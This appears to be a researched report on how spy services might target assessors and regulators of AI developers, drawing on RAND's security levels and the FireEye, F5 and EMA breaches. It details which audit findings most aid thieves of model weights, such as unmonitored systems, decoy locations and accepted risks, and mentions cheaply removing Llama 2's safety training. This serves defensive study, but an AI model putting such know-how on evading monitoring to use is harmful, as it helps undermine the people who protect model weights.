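# Security Assessors and Regulators as Espionage Targets

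## What assessors and regulators know about a developer's defenses

Companies that build advanced AI models let outsiders check how well they guard those models. These outsiders include assessors, which are private or nonprofit bodies that test or audit a developer's models or security, and regulators, which are public bodies with legal power to demand information. Both end up with findings, the notes, evidence and reports that record how the defenses work and where they fail. A foreign intelligence service planning a theft would want to read those findings first. No theft of findings about an AI developer's defenses was publicly known by early December 2026, so the lessons come by analogy from break-ins at a security firm and at the regulators of medicines, finance and chemical plants.

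### Model weights and the reasons to steal them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during training, which take up terabytes in the largest models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US research institute RAND, explains why a thief would prefer them to almost anything else a developer owns. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and someone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for training. The thief still needs computers to run it, at a cost RAND put at under half a cent for about 750 words, and needs to know the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

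Model theft does harm beyond the financial loss. A developer that runs its own model can monitor traffic, refuse requests and block users, but ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) points out that a thief's copy would run without that supervision. Safety training built into the weights does not help much either. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) describes how his group, Palisade Research, removed it from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

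There is good evidence that Chinese companies want the capabilities of American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accuses six Chinese firms of collecting billions of tokens (fragments of words) of output from American models to train their own, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The firms copied outputs without taking the weights, so the advisory is evidence only of that demand. Developers still seem to take the threat of espionage seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has been recruiting from the CIA.

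### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker that a system can probably hold off. SL1 stops amateurs. SL2 stops most professionals who are looking for an easy target, and SL3 stops criminal syndicates and the company's own disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading spy services, the sort they can run more than a hundred times a year. SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states give top priority.

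At SL3, RAND calls for two independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. It calls for four at SL4 and eight at SL5, where the weights must also sit on a network with no outside connection or inside tamperproof hardware that cannot output them. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

RAND acknowledges that the levels are rough. It based them on interviews with about thirty experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but increasingly disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a top state. RAND offered the levels for calibration and said they were not a compliance regime, but people are now trying to make them more formal. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, put a RAND standard for SL3 and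 a separate proposal for SL5 data centers on a workshop agenda.

Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed in February 2024 that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarizes that report and attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the rating, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is weak evidence for a precise rating. But Anthropic had itself written in August that sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-days (software flaws that the maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed), were "out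 of scope" for its current safeguards. The reviews are probably right that neither company could reliably keep out a capable state.

Some of the findings also leaked when someone told a newspaper how the reviews had ended. Only one number for each company became public, and by Anthropic's account the reviewers had reached it from outside the companies. A spy service would learn very little from those numbers, but a great deal more from the files of an assessor who had access inside a company.

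### What an assessor may hold

From SL2 upward, RAND's security levels require an accredited third party to review the system and try to break into it before it counts as secure. By SL3 the outsiders are a red team, specialists with permission to attack an organization as a real adversary would. RAND recommends giving this team the system's design and code, employee credentials so that it can play a disloyal insider, and any other access that would let it test more of the system. The developer also keeps a register of its known risks, which an assessor would naturally ask to see.

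An assessor who does all this properly could come away with the following.

| Held by the assessor | What it saves an attacker | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Network and access diagrams | Exploring the network from inside, with a chance of discovery at each step | Years for buildings and hardware, months for software |
| Names of people with privileged access | Working out whom to bribe, threaten or impersonate | Months for the access, decades for the personal details |
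| Unpatched flaws | Finding or buying a way in | Days or weeks once a fix exists |
| Test results | Attempts that would have failed or set off an alarm | Until the next redesign or retest |
| Monitoring gaps | Much of the risk of getting caught | Until someone closes the gap, which can take a day or a year |
| Accepted risks | Guessing which weaknesses will still be there next year | Until management changes its mind |
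| Repair dates | Guessing how long a way in will stay open | Until the date, or later if the work slips |

The lifetimes are estimates. RAND gives none for findings, but some of its deadlines for installing updates offer a rough guide. At SL1, a company should install software updates within two weeks, or a month if that is difficult. At SL3, it has two days for critical updates on personal devices and seven days on production systems. So a stolen list of missing updates should be nearly worthless within a month at a well-run developer. But these deadlines only start when a vendor releases a fix, so they don't indicate how long zero-days or mistakes in the developer's own code will stay useful to a thief. People also miss deadlines. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began on an employee's home computer, with a flaw for which a fix had existed for more than two years.

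The names of people with access to the weights stay useful to an attacker for longer. At SL3, RAND would let no more than 20 people copy the weights and no more than 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. Limiting access is sound practice, but it also makes the list of those people more valuable, since an attacker who has it knows exactly which 20 people to study. RAND adds that a recruiter can hide whom he works for and choose a cover story that suits the target's beliefs. An employee who thinks AI is moving too fast might hear from someone who claims to want to slow it down. Personal details remain useful after an employee loses access, because very few of them go out of date. Ladish recalls the theft of 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, which held the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts, past relationships and foreign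 contacts.

An assessor may know more about a developer's monitoring than most of the developer's own staff do. One of RAND's SL3 measures is the honeypot, a decoy such as a fake copy of the weights on a badly protected server, which raises an alarm when anyone opens it. Most employees are not supposed to know which decoys exist. SL4 also calls for monitoring systems that most employees cannot see and that are not described in any document visible to them. A red team that has spent weeks finding out what sets off the alarms has, in effect, written such a description in its notes. The developer can move a decoy in an afternoon, but it will only know to do so if it learns that somebody else has read those notes.

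Of the items on the list, records of accepted risks would probably do the most damage if stolen. These are weaknesses the developer knows about and has decided not to fix, perhaps because the repair would slow research or require rebuilding a data center, so no scheduled repair will make the information obsolete. Anthropic's public statement that some attackers were out of scope describes an accepted risk too vaguely to help an attacker, but an assessor's files would name the systems.

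The items are also more useful to an attacker together. A flaw alone offers a way in that may not lead anywhere. The diagram shows where it leads, the gap in monitoring shows where the attacker could go unnoticed, and the planned repair date shows how long the attacker probably has to use it.

### Four kinds of loot

A thief may take more than findings from an assessor or regulator. Reports of a breach often fail to distinguish between four kinds of stolen material, even though the victims and remedies differ for each.

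Attack tools are the software that a red team uses to break into systems. A thief can use them against anyone, including organizations that never hired the assessor. The WannaCry ransomware, which by RAND's count infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, relied on a tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. But the owner of stolen tools can publish ways to detect and block them, as the security firm FireEye did in 2020.

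Stolen findings about clients endanger only the clients they describe, but they show an attacker exactly where those clients are weak. Publishing the findings would only expose those weaknesses to more attackers. Each client has to fix the weaknesses on its own list, starting with those an attacker could use soonest, and it can't begin until the assessor tells it what was stolen.

Regulators more often lose documents that companies have submitted, such as plans, procedures, descriptions of systems and commercial secrets. In these filings, companies mostly describe how their defenses are meant to work, so an attacker would learn less from them than from a red team's notes. But regulators hold many more documents, because they may have filings from every company in an industry, not just from clients who chose to hire them, as an assessor does.

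Credentials and trusted connections, such as passwords, keys and remote links, let a thief log in directly to the client's own systems. The SL3 test creates this exposure because the red team gets working employee credentials. In Ladish's account of the F-35 fighter project, Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies involved and used that access to reach others. A client can cancel a password in minutes, which makes this the easiest kind of theft to neutralize if somebody notices it. However, RAND warns that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them.

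In practice the boundaries leak. A test report may quote a password that worked, and a company's filing may have the regulator's criticisms attached.

### Why checking creates another target

Outside assessments create findings that need protecting, but RAND argues that outsiders need some way to judge a developer's security because a single security team's idiosyncratic view can have consequences well beyond the company. The reviewers behind the December rating had no inside access and so no internal secrets to lose, but Anthropic could dispute the result on that ground in its reply. Inside access reveals things that nobody could see from outside. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, written with unusual inside access, which described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center. Arnold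 wants government auditors inside the data centers that hold the riskiest models. The AI Assurance Levels, a scale proposed in January 2026, grade audits by how much confidence they support.

The counterargument is that every copy of the detail is one more thing to steal. RAND's list of 38 ways to attack a developer, written with weights in mind, includes vendors with access to information and extra, less secure copies of sensitive data. Findings are much smaller than weights, which makes them harder to contain in at least that respect. RAND suggests limiting what can leave a server holding the weights to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take about 285 years to get out, or 28 if the thief needed only a tenth of it, but a hundred-page report in plain text would take less than an hour. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with a similar difficulty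 in protecting research know-how, some of which a person can give away in a short conversation or by leaving a screen in view. A finding like "nobody monitors the backup server" could surely leak the same way.

RAND's security levels also leave a gap. The red team receives the design and code at SL3, but the developer doesn't have to designate details of its weight security as sensitive, or set rules against leaking them, until SL4. SL3 does require any supplier with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the developer, a sensible rule that would cover an assessor. But an assessor that matches an SL3 developer's security is also at SL3, which gives a capable state two places to break into instead of one.

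Assessors' findings are more useful to an attacker than diagrams or general descriptions because they record where a system falls short of its design. Good defenses should not depend on the secrecy of their design, and at SL3 RAND already tells defenders to assume that an attacker may have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. If OpenAI and Anthropic really are at SL3 or below, a top state may not need anyone's notes to break in, but stolen findings would still make the attack cheaper and harder to detect. Ladish's view is that the most advanced states can compromise almost any target but have to choose, because attacks are expensive and a zero-day that the victim notices may be lost for good. Second-rank states may well gain the most from stolen findings, since they could not have managed the attack without help.

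### What to ask about each breach

Actual breaches can therefore show how much an assessor or regulator endangers the companies it inspects, and asking the same six questions about each one makes very different breaches comparable.

1. What did the body hold? This sets the upper limit on the damage. It is often easier to establish than what the thieves actually read.
2. Who took it? A criminal will probably try to sell or publish the material, which at least brings the theft to light. A spy service has every reason to keep quiet.
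3. How did they get in? A guessed password and a zero-day call for different remedies, and only the first is plain carelessness.
4. How long did they stay? An intruder who reads the mail for a year sees findings while they are fresh, and sees the repair plans too.
5. What limited the harm? It may have been encryption, a quick warning, or just the fact that the most sensitive files were somewhere else. Luck counts as an answer.
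6. What did the inspected companies do next? They may change their passwords and bring repairs forward. They may also decide to tell the inspector less next time, in which case the breach has weakened the checking as well as the defenses.

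## The theft of FireEye's red-team tools, 2020

FireEye was a US security company that did two jobs an AI developer might also give an assessor. Its red team tested clients' defenses, and its investigators examined real break-ins, more than 1,000 of them in 2020. It therefore held findings on many organizations, including government agencies. Late that year it discovered that intruders had been inside its own network for months and had copied the red team's tools. FireEye published much more about this than most victims do, but it had a reputation to protect, and nearly all the detail comes from the company itself.

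### Entry through a software update

The attackers got in through SolarWinds, whose Orion software thousands of organizations used to monitor their networks. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, explained how at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). The attackers first broke into SolarWinds and tampered with its build process, the last step before source code becomes a finished product. They did not change the source code, so a programmer reading it would have found nothing wrong. In October 2019 they tested whether harmless code would reach the product. From March to June 2020, SolarWinds unwittingly released versions of Orion with a hidden entrance, which it now calls Sunburst.

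Counts of the customers or systems exposed range from 16,000 to 18,000. FireEye was among the very few where the attackers went further. Microsoft could see about 60 such victims, and the US government knew of about 100. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the senators that at least 1,000 engineers had probably worked on the operation. This was a guess, and Microsoft had some interest in making the attackers sound formidable, but even 100 engineers would be far more than an ordinary criminal group could muster.

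The attackers got in through an update, so a company that met all of RAND's deadlines for installing updates would have let them in slightly earlier, even though prompt updating is normally good security.

Once inside FireEye, the attackers first took keys and login tokens so that they could sign in as employees did. This also let them bypass two-factor authentication, the extra code sent to an employee's phone. They then entered the company's Office 365 accounts for email and documents, and after that they took the red team's tools. Mandia said this group targets specific people, almost as if it had collection requirements, the lists of questions that a spy service wants answered.

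Mandia told a senator that the attackers had been in FireEye's network for several months but were active for only a few hours at a time, as quoted in Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*. They might spend three hours on the network one day and then stay away for a week. On most days there was no activity to notice, and on the others it looked like somebody logging in from home, as nearly everybody did in 2020.

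### Detection and disclosure

FireEye discovered the break-in after an alert in late November 2020 showed that one employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told two House committees that such alerts are common whenever a popular new phone comes out. FireEye's staff followed up on this one anyway and found that the employee had not registered a new phone.

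The alert would have been very easy to dismiss. FireEye then put about 100 people on the investigation, nearly all of them experienced, but they still did not know how the attackers had got in when the company disclosed the breach on December 8. The earliest trace they found was on a SolarWinds server, so they took the software apart. The update contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable, and came to more than a million lines of assembly code, the barely readable instructions that a processor runs. They found the implant, Sunburst, and told SolarWinds on December 12. The next day they published signs that other victims could use to recognize it. FireEye also found a kill switch in Sunburst and triggered it with the help of Microsoft and GoDaddy, a company that registers web addresses. This stopped the implant from operating but did not remove intruders who had already used it to get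 into a network.

An assessor of AI developers would struggle to repeat this. Few nonprofits have 100 investigators to spare, and a small firm would have to hire outside investigators, perhaps in the same week as the campaign's other victims.

FireEye announced the theft about two weeks after the alert, on its blog and in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (reproduced in Board Cybersecurity, 2020). *Cybersecurity firm FireEye discloses that it was hacked, sending its shares spiraling* (Sebenius, 2020) reported that the company's shares fell by as much as 9.8% on the news. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate hearing, pointed out that FireEye had come forward voluntarily, and wondered whether the government would otherwise still not know about the whole campaign. Mandia wanted companies to be able to report confidentially, with protection from lawsuits, because fear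 of lawsuits and of a falling share price keeps many of them quiet. An assessor would be tempted to stay quiet for the same reasons.

FireEye said at once that a state was behind the attack but did not name one. On January 5, 2021, the US government called the campaign "likely of Russian origin". At the February hearing, Smith said that Microsoft had found substantial evidence pointing to Russia's foreign intelligence service and none pointing anywhere else. George Kurtz, whose company CrowdStrike was investigating the breach for SolarWinds, said he could not yet corroborate the Russian link but had no reason to think it wrong. On April 15, the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) officially named the Russian service, the SVR, with high confidence. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021),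 published the same day, states outright that the SVR stole red-team tools from an American security company. Neither document sets out the evidence, but the attribution fits what Microsoft had found on its own.

### What the attackers took and what they wanted

The stolen tools were fairly ordinary. FireEye (2020) said they ranged from simple scripts for exploring a network to whole frameworks comparable to Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, two widely available kits for simulating attacks. FireEye had already released many of them in CommandoVM, its free toolkit for testers. Others were public tools that it had modified to evade basic detection, and it had written the rest itself. None contained a zero-day, and all relied on methods that other red teams knew. A reader commenting on Schneier's blog post *FireEye Hacked* linked to an analysis by the security firm Bishop Fox that called the tools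 mostly open source.

The attackers may not have been after the tools. FireEye said in its filing that the attackers "primarily sought information related to certain government customers", which it did not name. Another comment under Schneier's post, written the day after the announcement, argued that FireEye's reports on its tests of government agencies, with their detailed maps of networks and equipment, were probably worth more than the tools. The comment is not evidence of what the attackers took, but its reasoning is sound and fits the fact that they turned to the mail before the tools.

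FireEye said it had so far seen no evidence that the attackers had copied data out of the primary systems where it kept customer information from its investigations and consulting work, and it promised to contact customers directly if it found otherwise. This assurance covered only the "primary systems", but according to Mandia's testimony the attackers were in email and documents, where consultants tend to discuss their clients and attach drafts. A test report in a consultant's sent mail would be as useful to the SVR as the copy in the official database.

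FireEye may have checked the mailboxes and privately warned the customers concerned. Mandia's statement to the House, eleven weeks after the announcement, covered the tools again but not client data, so it remains unknown whether the SVR got any findings. It would be a little surprising if months of access, aimed at particular people, had revealed nothing about the customers the attackers were looking for.

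### Blunting the stolen tools

FireEye responded to the theft about as well as a company can. It began by writing countermeasures, and had more than 300 by the day it announced the theft and more than 500 by the following February. Most were detection rules. A rule describes something a tool can't easily hide, such as a string of characters in its file or a pattern in its network traffic, and security software raises an alarm when it finds a match.

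FireEye then published the rules in formats that anyone could use immediately, including organizations that weren't FireEye customers. Yara rules search files, Snort rules inspect network traffic, ClamAV is a free antivirus program, and OpenIOC is a format for describing the traces an intruder leaves on a machine. FireEye also built the rules into its products and shared them with partners, including the US Department of Homeland Security, which added them to its own products.

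The last part listed the known flaws that the tools exploited, so that organizations could fix those first. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *FireEye Security Incident* passed on much the same advice, telling readers to look for vulnerable software on internet-exposed devices and update it as soon as possible.

Experts in RFE/RL's *U.S. Cybersecurity Firm FireEye Hit By 'Nation-State' Attack, Russia Suspected* (2020) raised a weakness of detection rules, which is that skilled hackers could modify the tools. If a rule looks for a certain string, changing that string may be enough to evade it. A patch is more reliable because it removes the flaw regardless of which tool the attacker uses, but it only works if someone installs it.

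Publishing the rules presumably hampered FireEye's own work too, since its red team would now set off alarms at any client that had loaded them. FireEye could accept this because so little of the collection was secret. It also owned the stolen tools and still had copies, so it knew exactly what to look for and could publish the rules without anyone's permission.

### Why the same response fails for findings

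If the attackers had also copied FireEye's report on a government ministry, they might have learned that nobody monitored the backup server and that an old administrator account gave access to every machine on the network.

FireEye could not write a detection rule to stop an intruder who has read the report. A rule detects a particular tool, and the intruder could use a different one or simply log in with the old account. Publishing the report would only help other attackers, and only the ministry can disable the account and start monitoring the server. If the weakness comes from how the ministry built its network, fixing it could take a year.

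Even the warning to the ministry is harder to get right. With stolen tools, it hardly matters which ones the thieves opened, because publishing detection rules for all of them places no burden on the public. A ministry has to decide which repairs to rush and which systems to take offline, so it needs to know what was in the stolen version and when the thieves got it. After an intrusion that lasted months, the assessor may not be able to tell. The safe assumption is that the thieves have read everything within reach, which leaves a long list of possibly exposed material.

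A theft from F5 in 2025 falls in between. F5 makes the BIG-IP products, which large organizations use to manage traffic and control access to their applications. SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025) reports that the company discovered on August 9 that a state-backed intruder had long had access to its systems. The intruder had taken parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed. Those flaws were findings in the full sense, and they concerned many customers. *Nation-State Actor Steals F5 Source Code and Undisclosed Vulnerabilities*, from Unit 42 at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reports a count of more than 600,000 machines behind BIG-IP systems exposed to the internet.

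But F5 had written the software, so it could fix each flaw once and send the fix to all its customers, who only had to install it. Assessors can rarely do this, because most of the problems they find are specific to one client's network and the way its staff run it.

The F5 thieves also took some material of that kind, namely configuration and implementation data for only a small percentage of customers, as reported in Field Effect's *F5 breached by nation-state actor; BIG-IP source code and vulnerability data stolen* (2025). F5 could not make stolen network settings useless with an update, so each of those customers had to work out what its own files revealed. Investigators found no sign that the thieves had reached F5's customer databases or support case system, according to *F5 Security Incident*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Access to support cases could have made the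 damage much worse, because customers tend to describe their problems frankly in them.

F5 told the public 67 days after it discovered the intruder, while FireEye took about two weeks. Such a delay is easier to defend when the stolen material describes undisclosed flaws than when it contains findings about particular clients. A vendor that announces stolen flaws before it has fixes ready mostly helps other attackers. An assessor has no such reason to wait, because it can tell each client privately on the first day.

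### How serious the theft was

The New York Times article that Schneier quotes called FireEye's loss the biggest known theft of security tools since the theft of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Shadow Brokers, a group that nobody has publicly identified, obtained the NSA's tools and published them in batches in 2016 and 2017. North Korea and Russia used them against government agencies, hospitals and large companies, at a cost of more than $10 billion. The article suggested that FireEye's tools would do less harm because the NSA builds its own digital weapons for particular purposes, while FireEye had mostly based its tools on malware that it had seen in other people's attacks.

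The two thefts had different consequences mostly because the NSA's tools were published online, where any government or criminal could pick them up. Before that, whoever stole them could have used them quietly for years. As far as anyone knows, the SVR kept FireEye's tools to itself. Four months after that theft became public, U.S. Treasury officials still wrote only that the tools would create new opportunities for attackers if the SVR used or released them.

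The NSA case also shows that a fix protects only the organizations that apply it. WannaCry spread in May 2017 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool that exploited it. Many organizations had not installed the patch in those two months. FireEye's list of flaws to patch also depended on organizations acting on it, but the flaws were old and well known, so careful organizations had probably fixed most of them already.

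Leaked files can also remain informative for many years. In April 2026, Guerrero-Saade and Kamluk of the research group SentinelLABS reported discovering a sabotage program that predated Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, by about five years. They found it through a reference in files the Shadow Brokers had leaked nearly a decade earlier.

Nobody appears to have caught FireEye's stolen tools in use. The company had seen no sign of it in December 2020, Mandia told the House the same on February 26, 2021, and there seem to be no later reports of such an attack. This is only limited evidence that the tools went unused. Many of them were public, so an attack with one would not prove that the attacker got it from FireEye, and a modified tool might not match any of the detection rules. But FireEye investigated more break-ins than almost anyone and knew what to look for. If the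 SVR did use the tools, it probably used them rarely or modified them.

The attackers may have had little need for the stolen tools. FireEye did not think the theft would greatly advance their abilities, and an intelligence service that could hide an implant in SolarWinds' build process hardly needed help scanning networks. One plausible benefit is that a state could use someone else's tools in risky operations and keep its best ones in reserve, as an expert suggested in a New York Times line that a reader quoted in a comment on Schneier's post.

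By late 2026 an attacker had even less reason to steal such tools. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*, described how criminals had adopted ARTEX, a new program that uses AI agents to test defenses, much faster than they had adopted Cobalt Strike and Metasploit. Jones (2026), in *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe*, reported that spies had adopted it too.

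AI tools of this kind probably also make some findings less valuable to an attacker. If an agent can find an unpatched server in minutes, an assessor's list of unpatched servers saves the attacker only those minutes. It is harder for an agent to learn which alarms nobody watches, because it would have to set one off to find out, and it can't scan for management's decision to tolerate a weakness for another year.

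The theft of the tools did little demonstrable harm, partly because FireEye responded quickly. The information about government customers was potentially far more damaging, but nobody outside the company and the two governments seems to know how much of it the SVR got.

### State targeting of security firms since 2020

Uren (2025), in *Security Vendors Are Constantly Being Attacked*, judged that state attacks on security firms had grown in scale and become a constant threat. He was commenting on *Top Tier Target*, in which the US security company SentinelOne described the attempts against it in unusual detail. SentinelOne says attackers are interested because breaking into a security company may show them how thousands of other networks are protected. The company sells protection and has a motive to stress the danger, but its explanation matches what the SVR seems to have wanted from FireEye.

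SentinelLABS's *Follow the Smoke*, published about six weeks later, gave a fuller account of the Chinese attempts. In October 2024, hackers whom SentinelOne links to China with high confidence mapped some of the company's internet-facing servers. SentinelOne noticed the activity as it began and believes the hackers only checked which servers they could reach, probably to prepare for later action.

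At the start of 2025, the researchers found that hackers also linked to China had broken into a supplier that managed hardware for SentinelOne's employees. SentinelOne's earlier account dated this break-in to 2024. A firm that handles employees' laptops is well placed to tamper with them before delivery. SentinelOne checked its hardware, software and networks and found no sign of compromise. The supplier was one of more than 70 victims of the same malware, so the hackers may not have been targeting SentinelOne, and SentinelLABS left that question open.

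SentinelOne tracked about 360 fake identities and more than 1,000 job applications that it linked to North Korean IT workers, including some applications to the team that builds its intelligence systems. Many of these workers mainly want to earn a salary for the regime. But if an assessor hired one, that person would have proper credentials and a reason to open client files, and would never need to register a second phone on anyone's account. SentinelOne's recruiters were already filtering out fake applicants before the security staff approached them, and they improved once the two teams shared what they knew. An assessor that hires remotely could have its own recruiters and security staff work together in this way at little expense.

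The F5 theft of 2025 is the clearest recent case of a state obtaining what it sought, and Lowenstein Sandler notes that it has since been attributed to a Chinese espionage group. Two cases from the autumn of 2026 are less clear. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese APT Exploited BeyondTrust Vulnerability as Zero-Day*, reported that a Chinese group had been using an unknown flaw in a product from the security vendor BeyondTrust since August. This was an attack on the vendor's customers through its product, much as attackers had used Orion against FireEye, rather than a break-in at BeyondTrust itself.

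The other victim was CrowdSec, a security firm. A thief copied about 170 of its private code repositories, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026). The thief used a login token exposed in an earlier attack on TanStack, a set of popular programming libraries. The token belonged to a former employee's account, which still had access to the repositories. Nobody has publicly tied a state to the theft.

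## The breach of the European Medicines Agency, 2020

In late 2020, intruders stole documents about COVID-19 vaccines from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union. Some of the documents soon appeared online, and the agency said somebody had arranged them in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. As far as anyone knows, the attackers who breached FireEye in the same weeks never published what they took.

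### Why EMA held the vaccine makers' documents

A company seeking EMA's approval for a vaccine has to show the agency how it makes the product and what happened in the trials. During the pandemic, EMA read some of this material in installments before the company formally applied. EMA's *Minutes of the 110th meeting of the Management Board* (2020) show that by mid-December the agency was in talks with companies about 173 treatments and 47 vaccines.

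The intruders read documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted for the approval of their vaccine. In a statement quoted in BioPharm International's *EMA Launches Investigation into Cyberattack* (2020), BioNTech stressed that nobody had breached its own systems or Pfizer's in the incident. Oakes (2021) reported in *Updated* that the intruders had also seen papers from Moderna's pre-submission discussions with EMA. The companies' own security did not protect the copies that EMA held in Amsterdam.

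### What EMA disclosed, update by update

EMA announced the breach on December 9, 2020, in *Cyberattack on the European Medicines Agency*, a statement of a few lines with no details. In the first of two short updates that followed, EMA said the intruders had accessed "a limited number of documents belonging to third parties", meaning the companies. In the second, it added that it had hired an outside security firm. On December 22, EMA said the breach had affected only one IT application (Reuters, *European medicines regulator says cyberattack limited to one IT application*, 2020). It said in the same update that the intruders had mainly wanted data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines.

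EMA did not say which "one application" the intruders had accessed, and the material that came out later included screenshots from several mailboxes. If the application was the email system, or something connected to it, the intruders may have been able to read about any medicine under review. FireEye's assurance about its "primary systems" was similarly vague.

The fourth update, on January 12, 2021, disclosed that some of the companies' documents had leaked onto the internet. That week the Italian security firm Yarix said it had found a forum post with more than 33 megabytes of files, according to *Cyberattack* (Mezher, 2021). *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021), an article in the medical journal The BMJ, puts the total at more than 40 megabytes. That is so little data that it would have taken only about 100 hours to get out, even under RAND's suggested limit of 400 kilobytes an hour.

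EMA then gave two different accounts of how the perpetrators had altered the leaked material. On January 15 it said the leak included confidential emails from November about the evaluation of vaccines, and that the perpetrators had "manipulated" some of the correspondence before publishing it. This suggests that they had rewritten the emails. Ten days later, in its sixth update, EMA said that the individual emails were authentic, but that the perpetrators had selected and combined data from different users, taken screenshots from multiple folders and mailboxes, and added their own titles. It also said that not all the documents had been published in full and that some might have been taken out of context.

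Most of the manipulation that EMA described was editing, and the agency gave no example of a forged sentence. The first version of events has persisted. CCDCOE's *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, a case summary from a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center, quotes the correction but still calls the documents "altered".

### How the intruders got in

None of EMA's updates explains how the hackers got in, so the public account comes from journalists. DutchNews.nl's *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (2020) reported that the agency discovered the breach when it noticed that an employee appeared to be logging in at unusual times. Hackers were using the employee's account and had somehow got past its two-factor authentication.

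In March 2021 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant offered an explanation, which CCDCOE summarizes. The attackers emailed selected employees while posing as their colleagues, and tricked some of them into installing malware that let the attackers read email traffic. In that traffic they noticed a zip file containing a token for a new user, which is data that links a phone app to an account so that the app can generate login codes. The attackers used the token to link their own device to the account and logged in while hiding their internet addresses.

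FireEye had detected its intruders through a newly registered phone, but at EMA the token belonged to a new user, who would be expected to register a device, so the registration itself probably looked normal. A simple remedy is to hand over such a token in person, or at least send it by some route other than the email account it is supposed to help protect.

It is less clear how long the intruders stayed. The day after the announcement, EMA's head, Emer Cooke, told a committee of the European Parliament that the attack had taken place over "the last couple of weeks", as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack ‘Won’t Affect Vaccine Delivery Timeline’: EMA*. De Volkskrant's sources said the intruders had access for more than a month. EMA (2021) dates the detection to early December, so by the newspaper's account they got in by about the start of November. The longer figure is probably nearer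 the truth, because Cooke spoke when the investigation had barely begun, but it comes from anonymous sources.

### Who did it

Reuters (2021) reported that de Volkskrant, citing sources close to the investigation, had blamed the attacks on a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies. These were two separate intrusions. According to *Russian, Chinese hackers targeted Europe drug regulator*, The Health Master's repost of the longer Reuters story, the Chinese got in through a German university in the first half of 2020 and the Russians followed later that year. The leaked emails date from November, so if the newspaper's dates are right, the first intrusion can't have been the source of the leak.

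This evidence is much thinner than the evidence for the FireEye theft. Two German broadcasters and the Dutch broadcaster NOS had pointed to a foreign power in December, but none of them named a country, and NOS relied on a single source. No government appears to have publicly confirmed de Volkskrant's account. EMA declined to comment on it, Reuters could not reach the enforcement agencies, and Moscow has repeatedly denied Western allegations of hacking. *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet*, a note written by a Dutch government analyst a few weeks before the newspaper's story, states that nobody could say with certainty who was responsible. It mentions press speculation about Russia because the files had appeared on RuTor, a Russian website. That is hardly evidence, since people elsewhere can post on a Russian website too.

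The reported motives don't settle who was responsible either. De Volkskrant's sources said the Russians mainly wanted to know which countries would use the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and how much they would buy, while NOS's source described an interest in the approval procedure and the people involved in vaccine research. Both would suit a country with its own vaccine to sell. EMA was reviewing Russia's Sputnik V by March 2021 and China's Sinovac vaccine by June. But a government that only wanted market intelligence had no need to publish anything. The Dutch analyst thought that, if the documents really had been manipulated, an attempt to discredit the authorities would fit a state. Perhaps one service had both aims, or somebody else obtained the files. Russian involvement in the theft is plausible, but it is much harder to say who edited and posted the files.

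### What the leaked emails did to the argument about the vaccine

The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine delivers mRNA, a molecule that carries the instructions cells need to make a viral protein. A broken strand may not work. According to *The EMA covid-19 data leak*, a senior EMA official wrote in an email on November 23, 2020 that the share of intact mRNA had fallen from around 78% in clinical trial batches to 55% in the proposed commercial batches. The cause was unknown, as was the effect on safety and effectiveness. EMA raised two "major objections" with Pfizer.

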